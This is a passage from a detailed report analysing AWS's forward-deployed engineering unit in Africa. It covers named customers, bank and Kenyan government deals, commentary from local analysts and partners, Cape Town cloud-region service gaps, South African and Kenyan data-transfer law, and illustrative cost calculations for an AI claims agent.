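That argument came without any specific commitment. None of the August reports gives a budget for Africa, a number of engineers, an office or a start date. The $1 billion is for the unit's work worldwide, though ITWeb's headline, "$1bn AWS engineering firm to accelerate African AI", could be read as meaning that the money is for Africa. Constellation Research's June report on what the sum would cover listed kinds of spending but gave no regional shares.

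Ball separately announced at the summit that AWS had committed a further $1.5 billion to Africa until 2029, on top of more than $819 million since 2018. ITWeb's headline figure of $2.3 billion is the sum of the two, so over a third of it is past spending. Whitehead (2026) also reported the commitment, in *AWS Commits $1.5bn to Africa Through 2029 and Makes the Leapfrog Case*, published on 12 September by the news site iAfrica. Ball mentioned the commitment alongside the growing number of services in AWS's Cape Town data centres and the company's plans for more infrastructure and training. Malinga's report does not link any of the $1.5 billion to forward-deployed engineers.

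African companies can still ask for a pod. In June, Amazon told interested customers to contact their AWS account team and set no geographical limit. But an insurer in Nairobi or Lagos that asked in August could not have learned from the published reports where its engineers would come from or how long it would wait for them.

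## The markets and customers AWS named

Malinga reported that Jonathan Allen named six organisations at the Johannesburg summit that had started working with AWS FDE: the Allen Institute, Cox Automotive, the NBA, the NFL, Ricoh and Southwest Airlines. The same six appear in Amazon's June announcement. None is African; Ricoh is Japanese and the other five are American. AWS also mentioned several African companies in August, but as users of its cloud and AI tools, not as customers of the new unit.

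### The unit's first six customers

AWS described its work for only one of the six customers, the NFL. According to Amazon, its engineers and the league's staff built two products, NFL Fantasy AI and NFL IQ, which let fans explore the league's data. A screenshot of NFL IQ shows a ranking of eight college players hoping to turn professional, with scouting measurements for each.

Gary Brantley of the NFL said engagement from fans and broadcasters "was measurable from day one", but he gave no figures and no comparison with an earlier season. Marketing Edge still included his remark among "early results" that it found encouraging.

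The NFL's products were live before Amazon announced the unit on 30 June, so the engineers must have done this work before then. Taimur Rashid told Computer Weekly that the Innovation Center had helped the NFL after 2023, and Cox Automotive had worked with the centre too. At least two of the six had therefore worked with AWS's engineers before. An African company that hadn't might need longer, because the engineers would be seeing its data for the first time.

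The six customers are also an odd match for the regulated businesses and governments AWS wants most, because none is a bank, insurer or government body. Southwest works in a heavily regulated industry, but AWS did not describe its project. A bad lending decision could break the law, so a bank in Lagos would learn little from the NFL's experience with fantasy football suggestions, where a mistake loses a fan some points.

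### What the BMW, Jabil and Lyft figures measure

The most impressive numbers in the August coverage come from the Innovation Center's older projects. Amazon wrote that the centre had worked with BMW to reduce service disruptions across 23 million connected vehicles, but that figure is the size of the fleet and doesn't measure how much disruptions fell. The centre also helped build a factory-floor assistant for Jabil, an American manufacturer, for which Amazon gave no result.

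Amazon wrote that the centre had helped Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, resolve drivers' support issues 87% faster. This is the only figure that measures a change. The announcement does not include the original resolution time, the number of cases, the period covered or who took the measurement. The Capital FM article on allAfrica attributes the figure to AWS.

The 87% figure is ambiguous. Companies usually mean that the time fell by 87%, so an issue that used to take an hour would take just under eight minutes. If Lyft instead resolved 87% more issues in the same time, the hour would fall to about 32 minutes.

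An average can also hide the difficult cases. Suppose 100 drivers ask for help and each used to wait an hour. An assistant now answers 90 simple questions in two minutes each, while ten drivers with blocked accounts still wait an hour. The average wait falls by exactly 87%, to 7.8 minutes, although the drivers with the worst problems are no better off. These numbers are invented, and Lyft's improvement may well have reached everyone. But an insurer hoping for a similar gain in claims would want to see the waiting times for hard cases as well as the average.

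### A closer comparison for African banks

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a more useful example for an African bank than any of the unit's first six customers. Rashid told Computer Weekly that the bank had been sending employees to Seattle for over a year to work with the Innovation Center's team, and that the work had put several systems into production in business lending, risk management and core IT. He gave no figures for money saved or loans approved, and the article does not quote the bank.

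Those systems came from repeated three-week visits and a dedicated AWS team, so they don't show what a bank could expect from a single 45-day stay. A large Johannesburg bank might copy the arrangement, but a small lender in Kampala probably couldn't spare its best people for three weeks at a time.

Rashid mentioned other financial companies with agents in production: State Street, an American bank; Visa; and Itaú, the largest bank in Latin America. Itaú may be the closest match for Africa's big banks, since it also serves a middle-income country with many poor customers. The article does not explain what Itaú's agents do.

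### African companies in Ball's speech

Jyoti Ball gave three African examples at the summit. Malinga's September report of the speech does not connect any of them to AWS FDE.

AWS named only one customer, Aerobotics, a Cape Town company that combines images from drones, satellites and mobile devices to monitor the health of 65 million trees. It uses Amazon SageMaker, AWS's platform for building machine-learning models. Ball said that AWS's global infrastructure had helped the company expand into 18 countries, including the United States. These figures describe the size of the business, not whether farmers lost fewer trees. Aerobotics also makes AI products, so it presumably has the kind of engineers that a typical pod customer lacks.

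Ball's second example was an East African insurer that took a product from concept to production in 20 days. She did not name the country, and the insurer does not appear to have identified itself publicly since. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check what the product was, or whether "production" meant thousands of customers or a single branch.

The third was a financial technology firm that serves informal shops and traders. Malinga calls it "local", which in a Johannesburg publication probably means South African, but several South African firms fit that description. The firm uses generative AI for know-your-customer checks, which confirm customers' identities before a financial company serves them. Ball said this had made it economically viable to serve people who had been difficult to reach.

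In a hypothetical example, if a clerk's check costs $5 and a small trader's account earns the firm $4 a year, the firm loses $1 on each new trader in the first year. If software cuts the cost of the check to 50 cents, the firm makes $3.50 instead. Ball did not give the real costs, the number of new customers, or the rate at which the software approves people it should have refused.

Ball used these companies to argue that Africans should build and own AI instead of only consuming it. They were local firms making their own products with AWS's tools. Allen, by contrast, was offering AWS's engineers to companies that needed help.

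### What the banks said

AWS listed two South African bankers as keynote speakers: Kevin Mitchell, chief digital officer of FirstRand, and Khomotso Molabe, whom it described as Standard Bank Group's chief information officer. *Standard Bank CIO talks about that hack and managing AI token budgets* (Schutters, 2026) instead gives that title to Jörg Fischer, who spoke to the South African news outlet Daily Maverick at the summit. Schutters also says that executives from FNB, FirstRand's retail bank, showed AI models on stage, but does not describe the models.

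Fischer's account is the most detailed. Standard Bank builds AI applications internally on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that gives companies access to models from several developers. Each application has a separate account, so the bank can see what each one costs and switch it to a cheaper model or turn it off. Fischer manages the bank's other AI spending differently. General office tools come with a licence fee, and staff may experiment with them freely. Software developers use more expensive tools that charge by the token, so each developer has a soft spending cap and can spend more by showing a need.

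He also discussed an April data breach in which an attacker held 1.2 terabytes of the group's data to ransom. Fischer said the attacker had not reached the systems that handle banking transactions. The stolen data consisted of PDFs, spreadsheets and other staff files, which he said were hard to govern because they had no common structure. An AI agent that helps bank staff would probably need to read many similar files, so the bank would first have to work out who may see which files.

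Two days before the summit, the South African news site TechCentral reported that Standard Bank had named Bedrock as its main AI platform. More than 39,000 employees, or 72% of the workforce, were actively using generative AI. About a third of the technology staff used AI coding tools, and the bank put the productivity gain in early uses at roughly 20%. It did not disclose how it had measured the gain or for how many people. If everyone using the tools gained 20%, and each member of the technology staff had previously produced about the same amount, the department's total output would rise by about 7%.

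Standard Bank resembles the customer Amazon described in June. Six days after the summit, the group announced in *We’ve positioned AI as a long-term competitive capability* (2026) that it was moving beyond experiments and making AI a core part of the organisation. But it already builds on AWS with its own staff, and Fischer did not mention forward-deployed engineers in the interview. The bank might want a pod for a particularly hard project, but a smaller bank without staff who can do this work would need one more.

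### Countries and sectors

Allen spoke of "African enterprises", and the August reports do not quote him on any particular country. Marketing Edge made its own comment on what the unit could mean for "Nigerian and African businesses". Neither that comment nor the Kenyan coverage is evidence that AWS had chosen Nigeria or Kenya as a market for the unit.

The sectors were a little clearer. Capital FM repeated Amazon's list of regulated industries, financial services and government. Ball expected African companies to develop AI for agriculture, financial services and insurance. The two lists overlap mainly in finance, where AWS also has some of its best-known African cloud customers.

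### The agreement with Kenya's Technopolis Development Authority

AWS reached a separate agreement that August with Kenya's Technopolis Development Authority, the government body that runs the Konza Technopolis technology hub. It covered cloud computing and training. Omelo (2026), in *Konza, Amazon Partner to drive Kenya's digital transformation*, reported the agreement in The Standard on 13 August, six days before the summit. Whitehead (2026), in *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement*, covered it on 21 August, the same day as Capital FM's story about the $1 billion. Someone who read both 21 August stories could reasonably have thought that the engineers were coming to Konza.

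The agreement covers business development, skills, infrastructure and support for start-ups. The authority's staff and young Kenyans will be able to earn AWS certifications. Start-ups will get mentoring and credits towards their cloud bills. The two sides also plan a start-up support centre at Konza and an AWS Outpost, which is AWS equipment that runs at a customer's site but stays connected to the wider cloud. Musoba (2026), in *Konza, AWS Explore Local Cloud Outpost, Startup Center in Kenya*, explained that the Outpost could help organisations that need to keep data in the country or get faster responses from their software.

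Reports differed on how firm these plans were. ITWeb Africa's *AWS, Konza team up on hybrid cloud infrastructure* describes a signed deal under which AWS "will provide technical leadership" for the Outpost. Musoba described the Outpost and the centre as proposals that the two sides were exploring, and noted that neither had been announced as operational. Both accounts can be right if AWS and the authority signed a general agreement and left the details for later. Technical leadership does not necessarily mean that AWS will pay for the equipment. Omelo, Musoba and ITWeb Africa give no opening date or budget.

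None of those three reports mentions forward-deployed engineers. The training could still help the unit's future customers in Kenya, who will need people to run their systems after the pod leaves. But a new certificate holder would need a lot of practice before taking charge of an agent that pays insurance claims.

### No named African customer by December

AWS said in Marketing Edge that it was too early for African case studies, which is believable given the dates. The summit took place 50 days after the unit's launch, so even a 45-day African project that began on launch day would have left AWS only five days to measure the results and get the customer's permission to publish them.

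That explanation was weaker by early December, because a customer that started the day after the summit could have completed two consecutive 45-day projects with more than two weeks to spare. Yet neither AWS nor any African company appears to have publicly named an African customer of the unit by then.

There may still be a customer that hasn't been publicly linked to AWS FDE. Banks are often slow to discuss their internal systems, and Allen's sequence of meetings and checks could have taken months to arrange. A consulting firm that led a project might also announce it under its own name and mention AWS FDE only briefly or not at all.

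Some likely customers for the unit already use AWS for other things. AWS lists African cloud customers including Flutterwave, a payments company that AWS says cut customer sign-up time by 60%, and TymeBank, a South African bank that moved 85% of its infrastructure to AWS. Absa, a large South African bank, has worked with AWS since 2015 and chose AWS as its preferred cloud provider in September 2025, according to Amazon (2025). All three relationships predate the unit, so they aren't evidence that any of these companies has hired its engineers.

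## How African commentators and technology firms responded

African journalists and technology firms published very little independent comment on AWS FDE between August and early December 2026. Arthur Goldstuck's article of 25 August, in the South African technology magazine Gadget, appears to be the only independent African analysis of the unit, although smaller outlets in Kenya or Nigeria may have carried others. The other August reports largely repeated the company's statements, though Marketing Edge added its own favourable opinion. In September Whitehead questioned AWS's comparison between AI and mobile money, a comparison that concerned the company's wider plans for Africa more than the new unit.

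African firms that build systems on AWS also published articles in 2026, mainly to promote their own services. They wrote some of the articles themselves and also appeared in sponsored interviews.

### Goldstuck on speed and cloud revenue

Goldstuck was cautious about AWS's promise of speed because so much depends on each customer's data and systems. He described an embedded engineer's work as learning how the customer operates as well as making the technical connections. AI agents can write those connections faster, but they can't decide for an insurer whether a clerk must approve every payment above $200. If half the insurer's branches keep their claims on paper, someone also has to scan the files before an agent can read them.

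Goldstuck also described the programme as "a powerful route to cloud revenue" as well as technical help, since the finished system will probably keep using AWS's services. Cloud providers are competing to host companies' AI systems, and a team inside a customer's business involves AWS more deeply in that business's operations.

The $1 billion investment equals just over two days of AWS's sales. CRN reported that AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $169 billion. AWS had 28% of the global cloud infrastructure market, compared with 20% for Microsoft and 15% for Google.

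A rough calculation suggests that AWS would find a large bank a far more attractive customer than a small insurer. If the unit served 1,000 customers and AWS wanted their extra cloud use to bring in $1 billion, each would have to spend an average of $1 million. An insurer whose claims assistant used $1,000 of AI services a month would take 83 years to spend that much. AWS also charges for the projects themselves, so it doesn't need to recover the full sum through cloud bills.

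AWS's commercial motive can also help the customer. If the insurer's staff stop using a bad assistant, the insurer stops paying for most of the computing, so AWS has a reason to build one that works. It has less reason to tell the insurer that a better claim form would solve the problem without AI.

In December, Goldstuck returned to the subject of cost in *AWS re:Invent* (2026), reporting from the company's annual conference that its chief executive, Matt Garman, believed unpredictable AI bills were holding back the adoption of agents. The cloud revenue Goldstuck had described in August comes from bills that customers may struggle to forecast.

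### Dependence on AWS's staff and on its platform

AWS responds to worries about dependence by pointing to the handover, which it told Malinga could spare African businesses a long-term need for "external technology specialists". Goldstuck explained that the handover is meant to reduce the risk, common in large technology projects, that essential knowledge leaves with the outside experts. Training and good documentation can reduce that risk considerably.

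Before the pod leaves, the insurer could test whether its staff can maintain the agent without help. The AWS engineers would deliberately break a connection, then stay out of the way for a week while the staff repaired it. The staff could also raise the limit for simple claims from $500 to $600 and check that the agent followed the new rule. If they had to call the pod on the first morning, the insurer would know that they needed more training or that the pod should stay longer.

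A company that no longer needs AWS's engineers can still depend on AWS's platform. The knowledge graph sits in the customer's AWS account, and the agent may also rely on AWS for its model, access rules and monitoring. The insurer would have to keep paying AWS to run all this, or pay to rebuild part of it elsewhere. The training could even increase this dependence, because employees who have spent 45 days learning AWS's tools would have to learn another provider's before the company could switch.

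Being tied to AWS matters less to a company that already runs most of its systems there, since one more agent changes little. An insurer that hired Microsoft's engineers would probably become similarly tied to Microsoft, and one that bought its own servers would need people to maintain them. AWS's reply to Malinga covered specialists but not the platform, so customers would have to find out for themselves how hard it would be to leave.

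The insurer could begin with ownership of the code. AWS says that customers retain the systems the engineers build, but "retain" could mean full ownership or only a right to use the software. The contract should let the insurer copy the code, change it and give it to another supplier. If an AWS partner leads the project, the insurer would also need a lasting licence for the reusable "harness" that the partner owns.

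The insurer should then check whether it can export the knowledge graph its own pod builds. AWS Context allows exports, but the same may not apply to that graph. The insurer could test an export by loading it into another company's database and asking 50 ordinary questions, such as which policy covered a certain house on 3 March. Even if all the answers were right, the insurer might still need new software to keep the graph up to date.

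The insurer's bargaining power depends on how much it would cost to move. In a hypothetical example, the insurer pays AWS $5,000 a month to run its assistant, and another provider offers to do it for $4,000. Moving would take two engineers three months and cost $30,000, so the savings would take two and a half years to cover it. If the insurer's finance director approves only moves that pay for themselves within a year, AWS could raise the bill by 30%, to $6,500, before the director would approve this one. If better planning had cut the cost of moving to $6,000, the insurer could recover it in six months at the original prices. The insurer should therefore ask for an estimate of the moving cost before the project starts, while the engineers can still choose parts that are easy to move.

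### Marketing Edge's favourable view

Marketing Edge was more enthusiastic, calling the unit "a potentially significant accelerant" for Nigerian and African businesses. It named security concerns, resistance within organisations and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems as the main reasons projects stall. It also valued the skills, workflows and reusable patterns that customers are supposed to keep, because building local AI expertise is a priority in African markets.

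But the argument relies on AWS's description of the service, and the article quotes no Nigerian company that has tried it or been offered a price. Engineers can fix the assistant's connection to an old database, but they will find it harder to persuade a head of claims who doesn't want the assistant.

Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described African needs differently at the same summit. "We have the infrastructure and the skills," she said, according to Gibson. Marketing Edge wrote that both were in short supply. Randery's description may suit a big Johannesburg bank, but Marketing Edge's probably fits many smaller companies better.

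### The comparison with mobile money

Jyoti Ball of AWS used the history of telephones to argue that Africa could advance quickly with AI. According to her figures, reported by Gibson, South Africa went from 4 million phone connections for 40 million people in 1990 to more than two per person in 2026, because it took up mobile networks instead of waiting for copper lines. African countries then built large mobile payment systems without waiting for conventional banking to spread, she said, and she expects a similar leap with AI. She said organisations that were ahead had the advantage in earlier waves of technology, but newcomers can now use cloud computing and AI to overtake them.

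*Africa's tech leapfrog* (Patel, 2026) covered the argument in the South African newspaper The Citizen the next day, and Malinga reported it at greater length in September. Two days later, Whitehead challenged the comparison on iAfrica under a headline that ended "The Analogy Has a Gap".

An older commentary on TechCentral also gives reason for caution. It noted that the Kenyan mobile-money service M-Pesa had succeeded in several parts of the world, but that it and similar products "have all but failed in South Africa", where Ball was speaking. It concluded that leapfrogging needs to suit local conditions, so a technology's success in Nairobi doesn't guarantee success in Johannesburg.

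AI also depends heavily on computing capacity, which Africa largely lacks. The newsletter idosum put the continent's share of global data-centre capacity at under 1%, though it has 18% of the world's population. Idosum did not expect Africa to become a serious competitor in computing or AI models in the medium term, but thought that value could also come from other layers, including the applications people use. An African company could therefore own a successful claims assistant but rent nearly all the technology it runs on, which would only partly fulfil Ball's hope of Africans "owning AI".

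Old records are another difficulty. A family with a mobile phone could do without a landline, but an AI agent at a forty-year-old insurer still has to read forty years of policies. A new insurer that has kept clean digital records from the start could move much faster. Ball's point about newcomers therefore applies better to start-ups than to many of the established companies that might want a pod.

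The comparison is popular beyond AWS. In B&FT's *Technological Leapfrogging in the AI Age* (2026), published in Ghana, Mark-Alexandre Doumba recalled students at the Harvard Kennedy School asking how African countries could produce AI as well as consume it. He answered that those countries should start with the right lessons from mobile money.

AWS's $1.5 billion commitment to Africa, which Ball mentioned in the same speech, had already been reported. CIO Africa's *AWS Investment In Africa To Reach $1.7B By 2029* gave the same 30.4 billion rand figure from an earlier AWS summit, with a different conversion into dollars. An Amazon fact sheet describes it as further investment in the Cape Town cloud region by the end of 2029, so the money is for AWS's own infrastructure.

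### African partners as competitors or collaborators

Independent firms already do similar work in Africa. CloudZA, a South African AWS partner that Jonathan Oaker founded after spotting the opportunity in 2015, helps companies move to the cloud and adopt AI. In June 2026, before Amazon announced the unit, CloudZA (2026) issued a press release about an AWS qualification in AI services that covers generative AI and agents. Later that month, it wrote an article for TechCentral promoting an event it had held with AWS on running agents at scale.

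Oaker described CloudZA's method in ITWeb's *Helping companies use AI with AWS* (2026), a sponsored profile published two weeks after the summit. The firm starts with a discovery session, works backwards from what the customer wants, and may take up to four months. That period covers the whole engagement, while AWS starts counting its 45 days after the initial checks. Oaker also said that many customers' goals don't need AI and that a simple script sometimes works better.

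Oaker did not discuss AWS FDE in the profile, and CloudZA does not appear to have commented on it publicly elsewhere. CloudZA's work overlaps with the unit's. For example, a Johannesburg insurer that wanted a claims agent could hire CloudZA or ask AWS for a pod. AWS could offer engineers who had helped build its cloud services, which CloudZA would find hard to match, but CloudZA could offer local staff who would still be available the following year.

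AWS could also bring CloudZA into the project. A pod might build the agent with two CloudZA engineers, who would then maintain it and install it in the insurer's other branches. This would ease AWS's shortage of engineers and give CloudZA work it might not have won alone. CloudZA would need the new FDE Competency as well as its AI qualification to lead such projects with AWS's endorsement.

African partners have good reasons to avoid criticising AWS in public, and those that rely on it for certificates and introductions may keep any doubts about the new unit to themselves. CloudZA credits an AWS programme for small black-owned technology firms with training its staff and helping it find business. ITWeb's *How AWS is helping to build SA's next generation of cloud entrepreneurs* (2026), from the same sponsored series, reports that the programme has supported 47 South African companies since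 2020.

Other South African partners were also selling speed. On the day of the Washington launch, LSD Open (2026) promoted an AWS-backed "sprint" that would replace months of cloud planning with days of work. The offer was for modernising cloud systems, but its promise was much like AWS's. In November, KineticSkunk's *Rethinking AWS in the age of AI* (2026) set out its chief executive's argument that security and resilience must keep up with AI-assisted development on AWS. A local firm could build a business on checking the systems that fast-moving teams, including AWS's own, leave with customers.

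The most direct comments from partners appeared in the American trade press and are not about Africa. Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of BizCloud Experts, a top-tier AWS partner, told CRN that the unit was "not a competitor to us" because someone would have to deploy its systems widely and AWS wanted to sell jointly with partners. Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ Forward Deployed Engineers Is A ‘Force Multiplier For Partners,’ BizCloud President*, also reported AWS's view that the traditional advisory model no longer suited AI because customers now wanted working systems instead of roadmaps. African consultancies that mainly write roadmaps therefore have more to fear from the unit than firms that can build and maintain the systems.

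## What a deployment in Africa depends on: cloud services, data law, skills and cost

An African company's AI agent will probably rely on AWS's cloud region in Cape Town, whether AWS's engineers or a local partner builds the agent. A region is a group of data centres in one area from which a provider offers its services. The Cape Town region opened in 2020 and is still AWS's only full region in Africa. AWS also opened an edge location in Nairobi, Kenya, in 2020, which moves data between local users and AWS's network but doesn't run customers' databases.

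### AWS's investment in Cape Town

The large sums in AWS's African publicity are mostly for the Cape Town region and are separate from the $1 billion for forward-deployed engineers. AWS's *South Africa Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) puts them at more than R15.6 billion ($819 million) since 2018 and a further R30.4 billion ($1.5 billion) by the end of 2029.

AWS gave the same two rand figures at its Johannesburg summit in August 2024, and CIO Africa reported them as $874.5 million and $1.7 billion. ITWeb Africa's *AWS to invest over a billion dollars to boost cloud, AI* (2024) also used the $1.7 billion figure. The promised sum in rand is the same at both summits, although the dollar figure is $200 million lower at the later one. The fact sheet's own conversions are also slightly inconsistent. At the rate it used for past spending, about R19 to the dollar, R30.4 billion would be nearly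 $1.6 billion.

In IT-Online's report from the 2026 summit, Gibson put the past spending at $890 million. That figure may be another conversion, at about R17.50 to the dollar, or a mishearing of "eight nineteen" as "eight ninety".

Neither rand figure changed in two years, although AWS must have spent something on Cape Town in that time. It has therefore probably already spent some of the "further" R30.4 billion, and the amount left to spend before 2030 could be well below $1.5 billion.

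### Models and agents available from Cape Town

Jyoti Ball told the 2026 summit that AWS had brought 154 services to Cape Town. Two years earlier, according to ITWeb Africa, AWS had counted more than 160. AWS may have retired some services or changed how it counts them. AWS Fundamentals' *Africa (Cape Town)*, an independent list, has 151. All these totals include databases, storage and networking, so they are a poor measure of how many AI services are available there.

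The most important AI service in AWS's Cape Town region is Amazon Bedrock, which became available there on 19 November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available in additional Regions* (2025). By November 2026 it offered a good choice of models. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, among others, but not Amazon's own Nova models.

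But these models don't necessarily run in Cape Town. Bedrock can process a request in the region the customer chose, keep it within a wider area such as the European Union or India, or send it to any supported commercial region in the world. AWS has not defined a wider area for Africa, and every model it offers from Cape Town has only the worldwide option, which AWS recommends for customers with no restrictions on where their data goes.

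*Scale AI in South Africa using Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference* (2026), an AWS technical post copied on the Hong Kong education site HKU SPACE AI Hub, explains how a company can block worldwide processing if the law requires it. For a Cape Town customer, doing so would block every model on Bedrock's list.

The company could then send its requests directly to another region. Claude Opus 5, for example, can process a request entirely within Ireland. The data would still go abroad, but the company would know which country it went to. The company could also run a freely downloadable model on rented servers in Cape Town, if it could get suitable chips and had staff to maintain the servers.

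A second gap is in AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, controlling what they may access and recording what they do. It does not appear to have reached Cape Town by November, when AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced new features in places such as Seoul and São Paulo. AWS (2026) had extended AgentCore to Bangkok, Malaysia, Milan and Spain in July. On 27 August, eight days after the Johannesburg summit, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore expands to two new regions* (2026) announced the addition of Northern California and Hyderabad. AWS also leaves Cape Town off its list of regions for Bedrock Agents, a related service.

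A pod can still build an agent for an African customer. It could write the agent as an ordinary program, run it on a Cape Town server and have it call a model through Bedrock, but the customer's staff would have more software to maintain after the pod left. Or it could run the agent on AgentCore in Ireland, but more of the customer's data would leave Africa.

Searching documents raises a similar problem. Software usually does this with an embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers that can be compared to find similar meanings. AWS's table lists several such models, but none for Cape Town. An insurer that wanted to search forty years of policies would have to send the text to another region or run its own embedding model.

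### One insurance claim from Nairobi to a model and back

Suppose a woman in Nairobi files an insurance claim for a burst pipe, and her insurer uses an AI agent that a pod built. The insurer keeps her policy on its own server in Nairobi and runs everything else from Cape Town.

The semantic layer first loads her record into the insurer's AWS account in Cape Town, which takes her data out of Kenya, and links it to her payments. The data may also go further, because the semantic layer uses AI to build the knowledge graph, and a Bedrock model called from Cape Town could run anywhere.

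When her claim arrives, the agent in Cape Town builds a request containing her name, her address, the plumber's invoice and her payment dates. Bedrock receives the request in Cape Town and sends it to a region with spare capacity, perhaps Virginia, Frankfurt or Mumbai. Her neighbour's claim, an hour later, could go to a different region. Bedrock encrypts the request in transit, but the model has to process it unencrypted. The answer returns to Cape Town encrypted, the agent saves its recommendation there, and a clerk in Nairobi decides whether to pay.

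AWS designed this system to keep stored data and activity logs in the region where the request began. The lasting copies of the woman's record should therefore be in Nairobi and Cape Town, with only temporary processing elsewhere.

There may be an exception for text flagged by automatic abuse checks. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, another copy of an AWS post, explains that Bedrock doesn't store requests or answers by default, but that for certain models, including GPT-5.6, it keeps what these checks flag. A claim describing a violent burglary might conceivably trigger one. Cape Town customers can't use GPT-5.6, but the insurer should ask whether its chosen model has the same rule and where AWS keeps the flagged text.

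The woman's data can also reach other countries when people view it. If an AWS engineer in Seattle opens her file to investigate a fault, someone in the United States has seen it even if every copy stays in Africa.

The insurer can reduce the risk at little expense by sending the model less personal data. Checking whether the policy was active requires dates and amounts, but not the woman's name or street. The agent could replace her name and street with a claim number and restore them once the answer reached Cape Town.

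### What the law requires before data leaves the country

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) does not require companies to keep all personal data in the country. Section 72 allows a company to send it to a third party abroad under any of five conditions. The first is that a law, binding corporate rules or a contract gives the data much the same protection as POPIA would, including if the recipient passes it on to another country. The other four are:

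- the customer consents;
- the transfer is necessary for a contract with the customer;
- it is necessary for a contract made in the customer's interest;
- it benefits the customer, who would probably consent but whom the company cannot practicably ask.

A South African insurer could rely on its contract with AWS to justify the transfer if the terms gave enough protection in every region where Bedrock might send a claim. It could also argue that it needs the transfer to pay the claim, but that argument is weaker because a clerk could pay it without a model.

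Medical reports need more care. Under section 57, a company must get permission from South Africa's Information Regulator before it sends health data or children's data to a third party in a country without adequate protection. With worldwide processing, the insurer doesn't know in advance which country will process the reports. Sending them only to Ireland, where European data protection law applies, would make the legal work much easier.

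The Nairobi insurer would have to transfer customer data out of Kenya even to use data centres in Cape Town. Section 48 of Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 allows this if the company has given the Data Commissioner proof of appropriate safeguards, or if the transfer is necessary for certain purposes, such as carrying out a contract with the customer. For sensitive data, Section 49 requires both the customer's consent and confirmation of safeguards. The Act counts property details as sensitive, as well as health data, so even a claim about a kitchen pipe may include sensitive data. The insurer could ask for consent on the claim form and have a clerk handle the claims of customers who refuse.

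Kenya's government can also require certain kinds of processing to take place on servers in the country. The AWS equipment planned for Konza might help a company meet such a rule, but a large model would probably still run elsewhere.

South African banks must also follow a 2018 directive on cloud computing and storing data abroad, issued by the Prudential Authority, which supervises them. The directive permits both, but it makes the bank's board responsible for managing the risks and requires that the regulator be able to access the data. Standard Bank's choice of Bedrock as its main AI platform suggests that a large bank can meet these requirements, but a small lender would have to do much of the same legal work with far fewer lawyers.

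Amazon's promise that customer data never leaves the customer's "governance framework" doesn't by itself restrict which countries the data can be processed in. If the insurer's own rules permit processing in any AWS region, a model in Tokyo could process the woman's claim without breaking the promise. To prevent this, the insurer would need to write the permitted countries into its rules and have the pod configure the software to enforce them. In its post, AWS tells customers to check whether worldwide processing is compatible with POPIA and recommends consulting their legal and compliance teams.

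A company that operates across borders has more of this work to do. *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative* (Munga, 2026) counted 55 governance regimes on the continent and argued that investors could no longer treat infrastructure separately from the rules on data. A pod could reuse in Nairobi most of an AI claims agent built for an insurer in Johannesburg, but the insurer would need new legal advice and perhaps a new consent form.

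### Skills after the engineers leave

AWS has trained more than 350,000 people in South Africa in cloud skills since 2017, and more than one million across Africa in cloud and AI skills. Malinga reported that it aims to train millions more. The South African total includes free and paid courses, and the fact sheet doesn't break it down by level, so someone who took an introductory class at AWS's free skills centre in Cape Town may count the same as an engineer with years of practice. The figure of 29 million students in CIO Africa's 2024 report is for AWS's free training worldwide.

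Marketing Edge and Tanuja Randery of AWS disagree over whether Africa has enough skilled people, and these numbers can't settle the question. The figures on AI use from IBM's survey and Standard Bank can't either, because an insurer may have hundreds of employees who use AI but nobody who can repair an agent.

It will need that person even if nothing breaks, because AI developers replace their models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 became available from Cape Town around January 2026, and AWS plans to withdraw it on 8 April 2027. An insurer that built its agent on that model would have little more than a year before it had to choose another, rerun its old test claims and check for new mistakes.

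Someone also has to plan for busy days, because AWS limits how many tokens each customer may use per minute. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each token the model writes counts as five toward that limit. A claim of 8,000 tokens with a 1,000-token response would therefore use 13,000, and an insurer with a limit of 130,000 could process ten claims a minute. If a storm led to 3,000 claims, processing them would take five hours. The insurer can ask AWS for a higher limit, preferably before the rainy season.

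### Prices in dollars and savings in local wages

AWS sets its prices in dollars, but the wages an African insurer saves by using an AI agent are in local currency. As a result, an agent that is profitable in London can be unprofitable in Nairobi.

The invented insurer with 20,000 burst-pipe claims a month recovered its $90,000 quickly because the agent saved $2 of a clerk's time on each claim, which could be ten minutes' work at $12 an hour. If a clerk costs $4 an hour, the same ten minutes saves only 67 cents. After paying 50 cents a claim for the model and $1,500 a month for local staff to maintain the agent, the insurer has about $1,800 a month left and needs four years to recover the $90,000.

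Suppose the insurer with the lower wages is in Kenya, and the shilling falls from 130 per dollar to 150. The model's price rises from 65 shillings a claim to 75, while the clerk's ten minutes are still worth about 87. The insurer's monthly gain drops from roughly 238,000 shillings to 38,000. Even if it had paid for the project before the fall, it would need 25 years to recover the money.

Saved wages are only one benefit. Customers whose claims are paid in three days instead of twelve may stay with the insurer, and clerks could use the time they save to look for fraud. But an insurer that can't estimate those benefits should be wary of a business case based on another country's wages.

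Some of the insurer's customers won't be able to use the agent directly either. Munga reported that only 36% of Africans use the internet, although more than 80% live within reach of a broadband signal, and attributed the gap mainly to a lack of skills and the cost of phones and data. If most claims still arrive on paper or by telephone, the insurer will have to keep paying people to type them in. It might do better to accept claims by text message, since mobile money also spread among people with basic phones.

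The choice of model could matter more than any of this. If a smaller model handled the same claims for 25 cents each, the Kenyan insurer would recover its money in about 15 months, even with the weaker shilling. Legal caution may raise the price again, because AWS charges more for some models when it has to process requests within one area, such as Europe, rather than anywhere in the world.
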